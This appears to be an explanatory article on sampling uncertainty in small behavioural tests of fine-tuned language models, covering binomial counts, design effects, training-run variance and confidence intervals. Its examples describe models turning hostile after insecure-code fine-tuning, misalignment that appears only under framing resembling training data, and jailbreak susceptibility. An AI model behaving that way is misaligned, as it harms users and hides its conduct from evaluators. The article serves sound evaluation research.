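# Sampling uncertainty in small behavioural tests of fine-tuned models, and how to specify further samples

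## What a small behavioural screen measures and what its failure can mean

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies use it to fit a model to a task. Researchers also use it to study how training shapes behaviour, by training a model on something narrow and looking for effects elsewhere. Two such effects have drawn much attention. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on, for example, code with hidden security flaws starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's output, even though that output never mentions owls.

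Researchers usually check for such an effect by asking the model questions and reading its answers. A behavioural screen is a small test of this kind with a pass threshold that the researcher sets in advance. The screen fails if the expected behaviour appears less often than the threshold requires. Failure means only that the count was too low, so a failed screen for hostile answers is good news.

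A few dozen responses can easily miss a behaviour the model has, so the natural next step after a failed screen is to generate more. How reliable the final result is depends partly on how many more the researcher generates, and on whether they choose that number before or after reading the first batch. There is no settled name for a written plan for the extra sampling that is completed before any new response is generated. Researchers call this plan an extension, an amendment or a follow-up registration, and "successor sampling specification" means the same thing.

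### The parts of a screen

In a small behavioural screen, a researcher sends each prompt on a list to a fine-tuned model one or more times and collects the responses, called completions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then draws one, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely option, so repeated sampling returns more or less the same text. At a temperature of 1, a common choice, the same prompt can produce the behaviour in one completion and not in the next. Evaluation pipelines often treat a model as a fixed function from question to answer, and the blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons to this habit.

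*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour. A single completion gives only a yes or a no, but the underlying probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the paper reports that for many prompts it is above zero but under 1%. A screen estimates the average of these probabilities over its own prompts, so changing the prompts changes the quantity being estimated.

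A person or a program then decides which completions count as hits. For simple traits, checking for a keyword is enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained models on text from a "teacher" model with a favourite animal, and counted a response as a hit if it contained the animal's name. Misalignment takes more judgement, and researchers usually use a second language model to assess it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. They discarded answers with a coherence score of 50 or less and, in most experiments, answers that consisted of program code. They counted a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30.

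The measured rate of misalignment depends on the instructions given to the judge. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, describes small models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless datasets. Some of them looked misaligned under the standard judge instructions, partly because a model trained on database queries would answer a serious question with a database query. The rates fell under new instructions, which described the training data and told the judge to look only for a general change of character.

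Judges also misclassify responses. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 320 responses. The judge flagged 85.1% of the misaligned responses and cleared 98.9% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 1% of responses from a model that never misbehaved, and about 9.5% from a model that misbehaved 10% of the time.

This is one reason to run the same prompts on a comparison model that was not trained to show the behaviour. The share of hits from that model is the control rate. Another reason is that many behaviours occur without such training. In the animal study, the untrained model chose the dolphin in 31.8% of its answers. The best comparison is often a model given the same fine-tuning without the part suspected of causing the behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code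 with models trained on secure code, because even secure code reduced alignment somewhat and they did not want to attribute that loss to the insecurity.

The last element is the threshold. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, for example, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) called a model dangerous at a given point in training if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. They chose this cut-off with the help of separate calibration data.

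Published designs vary widely in size. Gisler and colleagues used 50 prompts with 200 completions each, or 10,000 completions per model. The forum study used 48 prompts with 15 completions each, or 720 in total. Schreiber and Goldstein also had 720, but from 240 prompts with 3 completions each. A quick check on a new fine-tune may use only a few dozen completions.

### Three hits in sixty

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts and samples 3 completions for each from a fine-tuned model, 60 in all. The comparison model shows the behaviour in 2% of its completions. The researcher treats that rate as exact, although in practice it would also come from a finite sample. The smallest rate that would change the study's conclusion is 10%. The screen passes if at least 4 of the 60 completions show the behaviour, and it fails because only 3 do.

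To see what 3 hits might mean, start with the simplest model of how they arise. Treat the 60 completions as independent draws, each with the same probability *p* of being a hit. (Completions of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so this is generous to the screen.) The number of hits then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ hits}) = \binom{60}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{60-k}$$

The bracket counts the possible arrangements of *k* hits and 60 − *k* misses, of which there are 34,220 when *k* is 3. The part after the bracket is the probability of each arrangement. Substituting the control rate and the smallest rate that matters gives the following.

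| Hits in 60 | Probability if the true rate is 2% | Probability if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 4 or more (pass) | 3.2% | 86.3% |

The null hypothesis is that fine-tuning added nothing, so the true rate is the control rate of 2%. If the null hypothesis is true, the screen still has a 3.2% chance of passing, as the table shows, and such a pass is a false positive. The researcher set the threshold at 4 hits because a threshold of 3 would have had a false-positive rate of 11.9%, well above the 5% that most fields tolerate.

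The opposite error is a false negative, in which the screen fails even though the behaviour occurs at a rate that matters. At a true rate of exactly 10%, this happens 13.7% of the time, so the screen's power at that rate is 86.3%. For a fixed number of completions, a stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Tests this small can easily produce both false positives and false negatives. Some false positives are documented in the literature because somebody later collected more data. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a 10-prompt test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests after training on its own output. The refusal rate fell by 10 points, in line with earlier reports that such training erodes safety, but the effect did not hold up at 50 prompts. In the pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a model abandoned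 a correct answer in 5 of 24 conversations under one style of pushback and in 0 of 72 under three other styles. The difference had a p-value below 0.001 and a plausible explanation. A larger run on the same model produced 9 such cases in 636 conversations, only 2 of them under that style. False negatives are documented less often, since fewer people go back to an experiment that found nothing.

### Four readings of the failure

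Three hits in 60 is an observed rate of 5%, which is above the control rate and below the rate that matters. At least four situations could have produced this result.

The behaviour may be absent, in the sense that fine-tuning added nothing to the control rate. The model may still produce it occasionally, or the judge may wrongly flag it. At a control rate of 2%, a screen of this size returns 1.2 hits on average, and about one screen in eight returns three or more, so the researcher's result would be a little high but not unusual.

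The trait may also be present at a rate too low to matter. A true rate of 5% fits the count better than any other. Weak effects are hard to distinguish from no effect, even with far more data. In the animal study, the model trained on output from an owl-loving teacher named owls 3.6 percentage points more often than its control, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 10,000 completions per model (p = 0.131). Whether a weak effect can be ignored depends on the use. Ten per cent may be a sensible floor for a study of whether a training method instils a trait, but it would be too high for a developer worried about dangerous instructions. As Jones and colleagues point out, deployed models process billions of queries a day, so behaviours too rare to appear in a test can appear in deployment.

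A screen can also fail because the researcher was unlucky, even though the true rate is 10% or higher. As the table shows, a result of 3 hits does little to rule this out, since its probability is 8.7% if the true rate is 2% and 8.4% if it is 10%. A screen with no hits would also be described as "failed", but it would be much more informative, because the probability of that result is 29.8% at a true rate of 2% and only 0.2% at 10%.

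More completions from the same prompts can, in principle, show whether a behaviour is absent, weak, or strong but hidden by chance. They don't help if the screen could not have detected the behaviour at all. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher model, then asked it about animals using 50 prompts with 100 completions each. When the test used the same system prompt as the training (the standing instruction that precedes the user's question), 50.4% of answers at the most effective training setting mentioned wolves. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. A researcher who tested only with an empty system prompt would have concluded that the model had almost no preference for wolves, and the 5,000 completions would have made that conclusion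 look solid.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in a behaviour with higher stakes. They tested models trained to write insecure code for requests that gave a legitimate teaching purpose. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the same questions had a classroom framing that resembled the training data, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the framing. A tester who does not know the training data is unlikely to guess which framing to try.

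A screen can also be uninformative for more mundane reasons. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a project that fixed two pass thresholds in advance for unpiloted quantities. No instrument of the kind under test could have reached either threshold. The pilot that exposed one of these problems cost 3 yuan, in a project with 52,988 audited attempts. Sometimes the model does not produce enough usable output. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a housing survey with language models in place of respondents, one model finished 351 of 640 planned sessions and none of the 120 in one condition. The possible values for the planned comparison ranged from −5.078 to +5.139, too wide to provide an answer, and the paper warns readers not to treat this as a finding of zero effect.

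A count close to the control rate can mean either that the behaviour is absent or that the screen cannot detect it. To tell which, the researcher needs other evidence, such as a run of the same screen on a model known to have the behaviour.

Which of the four readings people choose depends partly on what they hoped to see. A researcher trying to instil a trait is disappointed by a failed screen, suspects bad luck and wants more completions. When the behaviour is unwanted, a failed screen is welcome, so researchers readily conclude that the behaviour is absent and have little incentive to sample further. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that in safety tests with three or fewer completions per prompt, about two thirds of prompts showed no failure even for a model with a higher failure rate. It predicts that readers of a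 benchmark would take such results as a sign of satisfactory safety. A larger test does not necessarily help when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm. This result is 0.77 times as probable if the true harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it would barely change the view of anyone unsure which rate was correct.

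## Completions, prompts and training runs as separate sources of variation

The binomial table applies to independent draws, but the 60 completions came from only 20 prompts and a single fine-tuned model. With 20 other prompts, or a model trained on the same data with a different random seed, the researcher might have counted one hit or seven. How much this variation matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

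### Three levels of chance

Some of the variation arises each time the model generates a response. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a model's decision on whether to refuse a harmful request changed between sampling seeds for 19.4% of prompts at a temperature of 1, and for 7.8% even at temperature zero, where in principle the text should not vary. *Phantom Gains* points to batching as a likely reason, because processing requests together on a server slightly alters the arithmetic. When one model answered the same 200 maths problems twice at temperature zero, 16 verdicts changed with 64 requests running at once, and 4 changed with one request at a time.

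The choice of prompts adds variation of its own. The researcher could have written many different lists of 20 prompts, and a list that happens to include two or three provocative questions will give a higher rate of the behaviour.

Fine-tuning is also partly random. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

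Suppose a study trains *S* models by the same recipe, gives each of them the same *Q* prompts and samples *K* completions per prompt. If chance acts independently at each level, the variance of the average hit rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{RQ}^2}{SQ} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{SQK}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The four numerators are the variance components. The first, σ²<sub>R</sub>, measures how much training runs differ in their overall rate, and σ²<sub>Q</sub> measures how much prompts differ in how readily they produce the behaviour. The interaction term σ²<sub>RQ</sub> accounts for the fact that a particular run may be unusually sensitive to a particular prompt. Finally, σ²<sub>C</sub> measures the random variation in whether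 a single completion shows the behaviour.

*K* appears in only one denominator, so extra completions per prompt shrink only the last term. Whether the other terms matter depends on the claim:

| Claim | What could have come out differently | Terms that count |
|---|---|---|
| This model shows the behaviour on these prompts | Completions | σ²<sub>C</sub> |
| This model shows the behaviour on prompts of this kind | Prompts and completions | σ²<sub>Q</sub>, σ²<sub>RQ</sub>, σ²<sub>C</sub> |
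| This training recipe produces the behaviour | Training runs, prompts and completions | All four |

The formula omits the temperature, the judge and the system prompt because the researcher chooses them rather than drawing them at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for temperature, model and scoring method. More data under one setting will not average out that setting's effect, and the paper recommends repeating the measurement under other settings or reporting how sensitive the result is to them.

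### What repeated completions are worth

Three hits can be arranged in 34,220 ways, and all three come from the same prompt in only 20 of them. If every completion were equally likely to be a hit, such a cluster would appear in about one in 1,700 screens with three hits. In practice clusters are common, because some prompts produce a behaviour far more often than others.

The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures this clustering. It is the correlation between two completions of the same prompt, and it equals the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose the average rate is 10% and *r* is 0.3. If one completion of a prompt is a hit, the chance that another is also a hit rises from 10% to 37%. This would happen if about 27% of prompts produced the behaviour 37% of the time and the rest never did.

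With *r* defined like this, the variance for one model on prompts of this kind simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{QK}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\,r\bigr]$$

The fraction is the ordinary binomial variance for *QK* independent completions. The bracketed term is the design effect, a name that *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965). Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the 20-prompt screen, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so its 60 completions carry as much information as about 37 independent ones.

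The researcher could then collect 600 completions by sampling the same 20 prompts 30 times each or by writing 200 prompts and sampling each three times. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a true rate of 10%.

| Design | Completions | Effective sample size | Standard error, prompts of this kind | Standard error, these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts × 3 | 60 | 37.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
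| 20 prompts × 30 | 600 | 61.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 200 prompts × 3 | 600 | 375 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Sampling ten times as many completions of the same 20 prompts raises the effective sample size from 37 to only 62. More completions of these prompts cannot raise it above 20/0.3, or about 67.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of reasoning into language model evaluation by treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The uncertainty of a score then has one part from the choice of questions and another from the model's answers, and repeated answers reduce only the second part. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the intraclass correlation is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.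 Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, because that makes the result look more precise than it is.

He also advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise. If the model answered a question correctly 60% of the time, it always gets that question right at temperature zero, and if it answered correctly 40% of the time, it always gets it wrong. The randomness within each question disappears, but the variance between questions grows, and in one of his examples it triples.

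Prompts can also be correlated with each other. Miller's clustered standard errors account for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem in small tests. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, found that the 67 tasks in his benchmark contained only 54 distinct inputs, so he repeated the main comparisons on the 47 tasks that had no duplicate. Similarly, 20 prompts made from five questions, each worded four ways, are closer to five independent prompts than to 20.

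In practice, *r* varies. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem under each of two sets of instructions. The models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. These results are for code at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower the correlation. Still, an *r* of 0.3 does not look like a pessimistic guess.

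Repeated ratings from the same judge have the same limitation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from the same model and found that, on one benchmark, the ten together provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

If prompts cost nothing, the best design for a fixed number of completions would be one completion per prompt. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), on a method for tuning models, uses this design because it has thousands of prompts to draw on. A behavioural screen rarely does, since someone has to write and check each prompt. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repetitions when prompts have a price. In terms of the intraclass correlation, it is

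$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a completion}}}$$

Three completions per prompt is about right when *r* is 0.3 and adding a prompt takes as many resources as generating four completions. Estimating *r* also requires some repetition, because one completion per prompt gives no way to tell whether completions of the same prompt agree. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three completions per prompt.

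### When the prompts are the whole question

The design effect is a penalty for generalising to prompts that the researcher did not use, and some claims don't need that generalisation. A company may want to know whether its model still gives bad answers to 20 questions that customers have complained about, or a standard may name the exact prompts that a model has to pass. Differences between prompts are then part of what the researcher is measuring, because a repeat of the test would use the same easy and hard prompts. The only sampling uncertainty left comes from the completions, and 20 prompts with 30 completions each reduce it as well as 200 prompts with three each, so the last column of the table gives 1.0 for both.

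For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, the ordinary binomial formula gives too wide an interval, because it counts the stable differences between prompts as noise. Zhou and colleagues pooled all the attempts on a problem set into one binomial interval and found that it was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. Whether such an interval is too narrow or too wide therefore depends on the claim.

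Researchers often report a narrow result, such as a rate on 20 prompts, and then draw a broad conclusion, such as that the model "is not misaligned". The broad conclusion concerns questions that users might ask, so the design effect applies. It also requires prompts that represent those questions reasonably well. The design effect formula assumes that the prompts were drawn at random, which is not true of prompts a researcher wrote by hand.

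### One training run is one observation of the recipe

A claim such as "training on insecure code makes models hostile" is about a training procedure. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the procedure from the artifact, the one model that a researcher tested. Conclusions about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. To study the difference, they trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, and developed a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling both the copies and the test items.

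Sixty completions from one model all share whatever was peculiar to its training run, so they are not 60 replications of the recipe. In the variance formula *S* is 1, so the σ²<sub>R</sub> term does not shrink as *Q* and *K* grow. A single run also gives no way to estimate σ²<sub>R</sub>, so the error bar leaves it out with no sign that it is missing. Experimental psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating something selected by chance as if it were the only possible case. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to studies that use one response to represent a prompt. The term also fits studies that use one training run to represent a recipe.

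Several studies have measured how much training runs differ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, repeating each combination five times with different seeds, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. The largest gap they found between models that differed only in seed was from 73% to 82% compliance. This was the most extreme of many comparisons, and part of the gap is completion noise, since the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. Fine-tuning raised the average compliance rate substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size.

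In *Phantom Gains*, the direction of the effect changed with the training seed. The study trained a model on its own answers to maths problems, keeping only those that agreed with the majority of its attempts. It then calculated the ratio of problems the model lost the ability to solve to problems it gained. The first seed gave a ratio of 0.55, a net improvement, but two more gave 1.53 and 1.33, both net losses. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points respectively. The evaluation already used 128 answers per problem, so sampling more answers would not have resolved the disagreement between seeds.

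*Phantom Gains* also reports that pooling the two later seeds into one test against a rival training method would have given a p-value of 0.0076. The paper declines to claim that result, because such a test treats the seeds as fixed, which three seeds cannot justify. It recommends at least three seeds, but that is a low minimum. If the accuracy changes are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average effect runs from about −8.7 to +8.8 points. Three runs were enough to show that the method is unstable, but not whether it helps on average. Emergent misalignment can be just as inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein found that three of their models showed a significant effect with one seed but not the other.

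*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The team started with 75 models that other researchers had pretrained, using three different seeds for each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

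Repeating only the safety training hardly changed which prompts worked. After a correction for sampling noise, the success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models that differed only in their safety training run. Between models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, the correlation was 0.811, not much higher than the 0.779 between models with different data. A researcher who fine-tunes the same base model several times can therefore expect the same prompts to be sensitive each time, at least if the fine-tuning resembles this safety training. The result may not carry over to another base model, even one with the same pretraining data.

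The overall rate was less stable than the pattern across prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the differences in overall vulnerability to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training, although the intervals around these shares are wide. Estimating the vulnerability of a dataset's models from a single model gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about the same as the standard deviation of the real differences between datasets (3.5 points). Comparisons of two datasets using one model each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. All of the models had at most a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

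### Too few prompts can imitate a difference between runs

Researchers who train several models face a further problem if they test all of them on a short list of prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules, which control how fast a model changes during training. They wanted to know whether any schedule would let the model learn the advice equally well and stay better aligned. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run both learned the training data better and scored higher on alignment, and recorded the largest lead in alignment score.

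On the 24 questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, the largest lead was 16 to 17 points out of 100. But when Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark of 320 harmful requests and subsets of it, the lead shrank as the number of prompts grew. On a harmlessness score, it was 15.7 points with 24 prompts, 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320. They concluded that the schedules made no meaningful difference.

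The lead of 15.7 points comes mainly from the interaction term, σ²<sub>RQ</sub>. Each run happened to do better on some prompts and worse on others, and 24 prompts were too few for this to even out. Completion noise cannot explain the lead, because the models answered each prompt 100 times, and with 2,400 answers on a 100-point scale it contributes a standard error of about one point at most. Prompt difficulty cannot explain it either, since every run answered the same prompts. The largest lead among many pairs exaggerates the typical error, but a researcher looking for the best schedule would have picked out that pair.

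### Which level to enlarge

The researcher with three hits in 60 can choose what to sample next by deciding which question to answer. If the question is whether this model reaches 10% on these 20 prompts, more completions of the same prompts will answer it. If the 20 prompts may have missed the subjects on which the model misbehaves, the researcher needs new prompts, written in the same way as the old ones so that they measure the same thing. If the claim is that the recipe does not produce the behaviour, the researcher needs to train more models with it.

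An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the choice of samples affects the precision of a claim about the recipe. Suppose the true rate is 10%, *r* is 0.3 as before, training runs differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the interaction is ignored. The original screen then has a standard error of 5.7 points. Expanding it to 600 completions of the same 20 prompts reduces the standard error to 4.9, and spreading the 600 over 200 prompts reduces it to 3.4. With only one model, the standard error cannot fall below 3. Testing ten models on 20 different prompts each, with three completions per prompt, also takes 600 completions but reduces the standard error to 1.8.

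That last design needs the most resources, because it requires nine more training runs. Sampling more completions of the old prompts takes only some computing time, so researchers are most likely to choose that extension, even when the open question is about other prompts or the training recipe.

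## What a count of hits can rule out, and how often a screen misses a real effect

Before generating more completions, the researcher can work out which hit rates the first 60 rule out. Three hits give an estimated rate of 5%, but many other rates could have produced the same count, and an interval shows which ones remain plausible. The calculations below treat the completions as independent, which is safe for a claim about these 20 prompts but understates the uncertainty in a claim about prompts of this kind in general.

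### Four intervals for one count

The percentage in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure used to compute it. If many researchers ran the same test and each computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage. If coverage is only 80%, one interval in five misses the true rate, instead of the intended one in 20.

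The simplest procedure gives the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate, *p̂*, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The Wald interval assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only for large samples. For 3 hits in 60, the interval runs from −0.5% to 10.5%. Negative rates are impossible, and the upper end is too low because it excludes a true rate of 12%, at which a screen still has a 6% chance of producing three hits or fewer.

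Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, starts from the candidate rates instead. For each candidate *p*, it uses the standard error that *p* itself would imply and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

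The centre shifts towards 50%, and both ends stay between 0 and 1.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) used the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. Their upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one has a 2.5% chance, and their lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one has a 2.5% chance. For 3 hits in 60, the interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is often wider than necessary.

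A Bayesian interval gives the range of rates that are probable given the data and a prior distribution, which describes what the researcher believed beforehand. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *k* hits in *n* completions the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, and a researcher who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. People often read confidence intervals this way too, but that reading is only valid for Bayesian intervals. A uniform prior gives a 90% chance to rates above 10%, which is odd for a rare behaviour, but with 60 completions it makes little difference to the upper limit.

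| Interval | 3 hits in 60 | 0 hits in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.5% to 10.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.7% to 13.7% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.0% to 13.9% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1.8% to 13.7% | 0.04% to 5.9% |

With three hits, every interval in the table contains both the control rate of 2% and the 10% rate that would matter, so the failed screen rules out neither.

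### How often the intervals contain the true rate

If the model's true rate is 2%, 29.8% of 60-completion screens contain no hits. The Wald interval for those screens is a single point at zero, which excludes the true rate. Nearly all the other screens give a Wald interval that includes 2%, so coverage is about 70%. The Wilson interval excludes 2% only when there are four or more hits, so its coverage is 97%, and Clopper–Pearson reaches 99%. No method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, because 60 completions allow only 61 possible counts.

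Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Intervals that relied on the central limit theorem fell short of their stated coverage, most of all in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

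That shortfall is small partly because the design drew true rates evenly, so only about a tenth fell below 10%, where behavioural screens usually operate and the Wald interval performs worst. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used a harder set of cases while building evalstats, a free Python package for analysing small evaluations. His simulations covered 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them at most 10% or at least 90%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a single yes-or-no rate.

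| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the collected data with replacement. Researchers like it because it needs no formula, but here it did no better than the Wald interval, and Arawjo advises against it below 100 items. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark score as the true value. The Wald interval's coverage was better on these samples, at 84.9% with 15 items and 94.9% with 100, probably because the benchmark scores were less often close to 0 or 100%.

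Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. Arawjo also settles on Wilson. In his figures, Clopper–Pearson intervals were on average about a tenth wider than Wilson's (23.0 points against 20.9), but their coverage never fell below 95.0%, whereas the Bayesian interval's coverage dropped to 81.0% in its worst case. Wilson is the better default for routine error bars, but a researcher who wants to state that a rate is ruled out has a reason to use Clopper–Pearson for its guaranteed coverage.

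All the methods so far assume independent observations, and repeated completions of the same prompt violate that assumption. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests whose questions came in groups and found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage when there were few data. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the grouping worked at every sample size. It gives each group its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate and whose spread is estimated partly from the data. In a behavioural screen, the completions of each prompt would form a group. Fitting the model takes a few lines of code and very little computing time compared with generating the responses.

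None of these intervals accounts for a judge's mistakes. evalstats includes a correction called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random subset of responses that people have labelled and adjusts the result. Arawjo requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items. He wants the correction even for good judges because, in his simulations with yes-or-no scores, closer agreement between judge and humans lowered the rate of false positives but didn't eliminate them.

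### When no completion is a hit

A screen with no hits is the clearest failure a researcher can get, and the one in which the common methods go most wrong. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent completions contain no hits is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is still 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

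The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 60 completions it gives 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%. For 300, both are 1.0%.

The formula also gives the number of clean completions needed to exclude a given rate. Excluding 10% takes 29, excluding 5% takes 59, and excluding 1% takes 299. A single hit raises these numbers considerably. If the sample size was fixed in advance, excluding 10% takes 46 completions with one hit, 61 with two and 76 with three. The example screen would therefore have excluded 10% with no hits or one, but fallen just short with two and well short with three.

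The table of intervals shows an upper limit of 6.0% for no hits in 60 because a two-sided interval reserves 2.5% for each end. Someone who cares only about an upper limit can put the whole 5% there, but should decide this before seeing the data. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet a criterion, uses 2.303/*n*, the upper limit for no hits at 90% confidence. For 60 completions that would give 3.8%, which is lower only because the confidence level is lower.

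Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 for medical studies, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces how it spread to emergency medicine and reliability engineering. People in those fields are also tempted to conclude that failures cannot happen after a run of patients or components without one. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true probability of 0.5% will be absent from a run of 299 trials 22% of the time. A researcher who sees such a run may correctly say that the rate is below 1%, but would be wrong to say it is zero.

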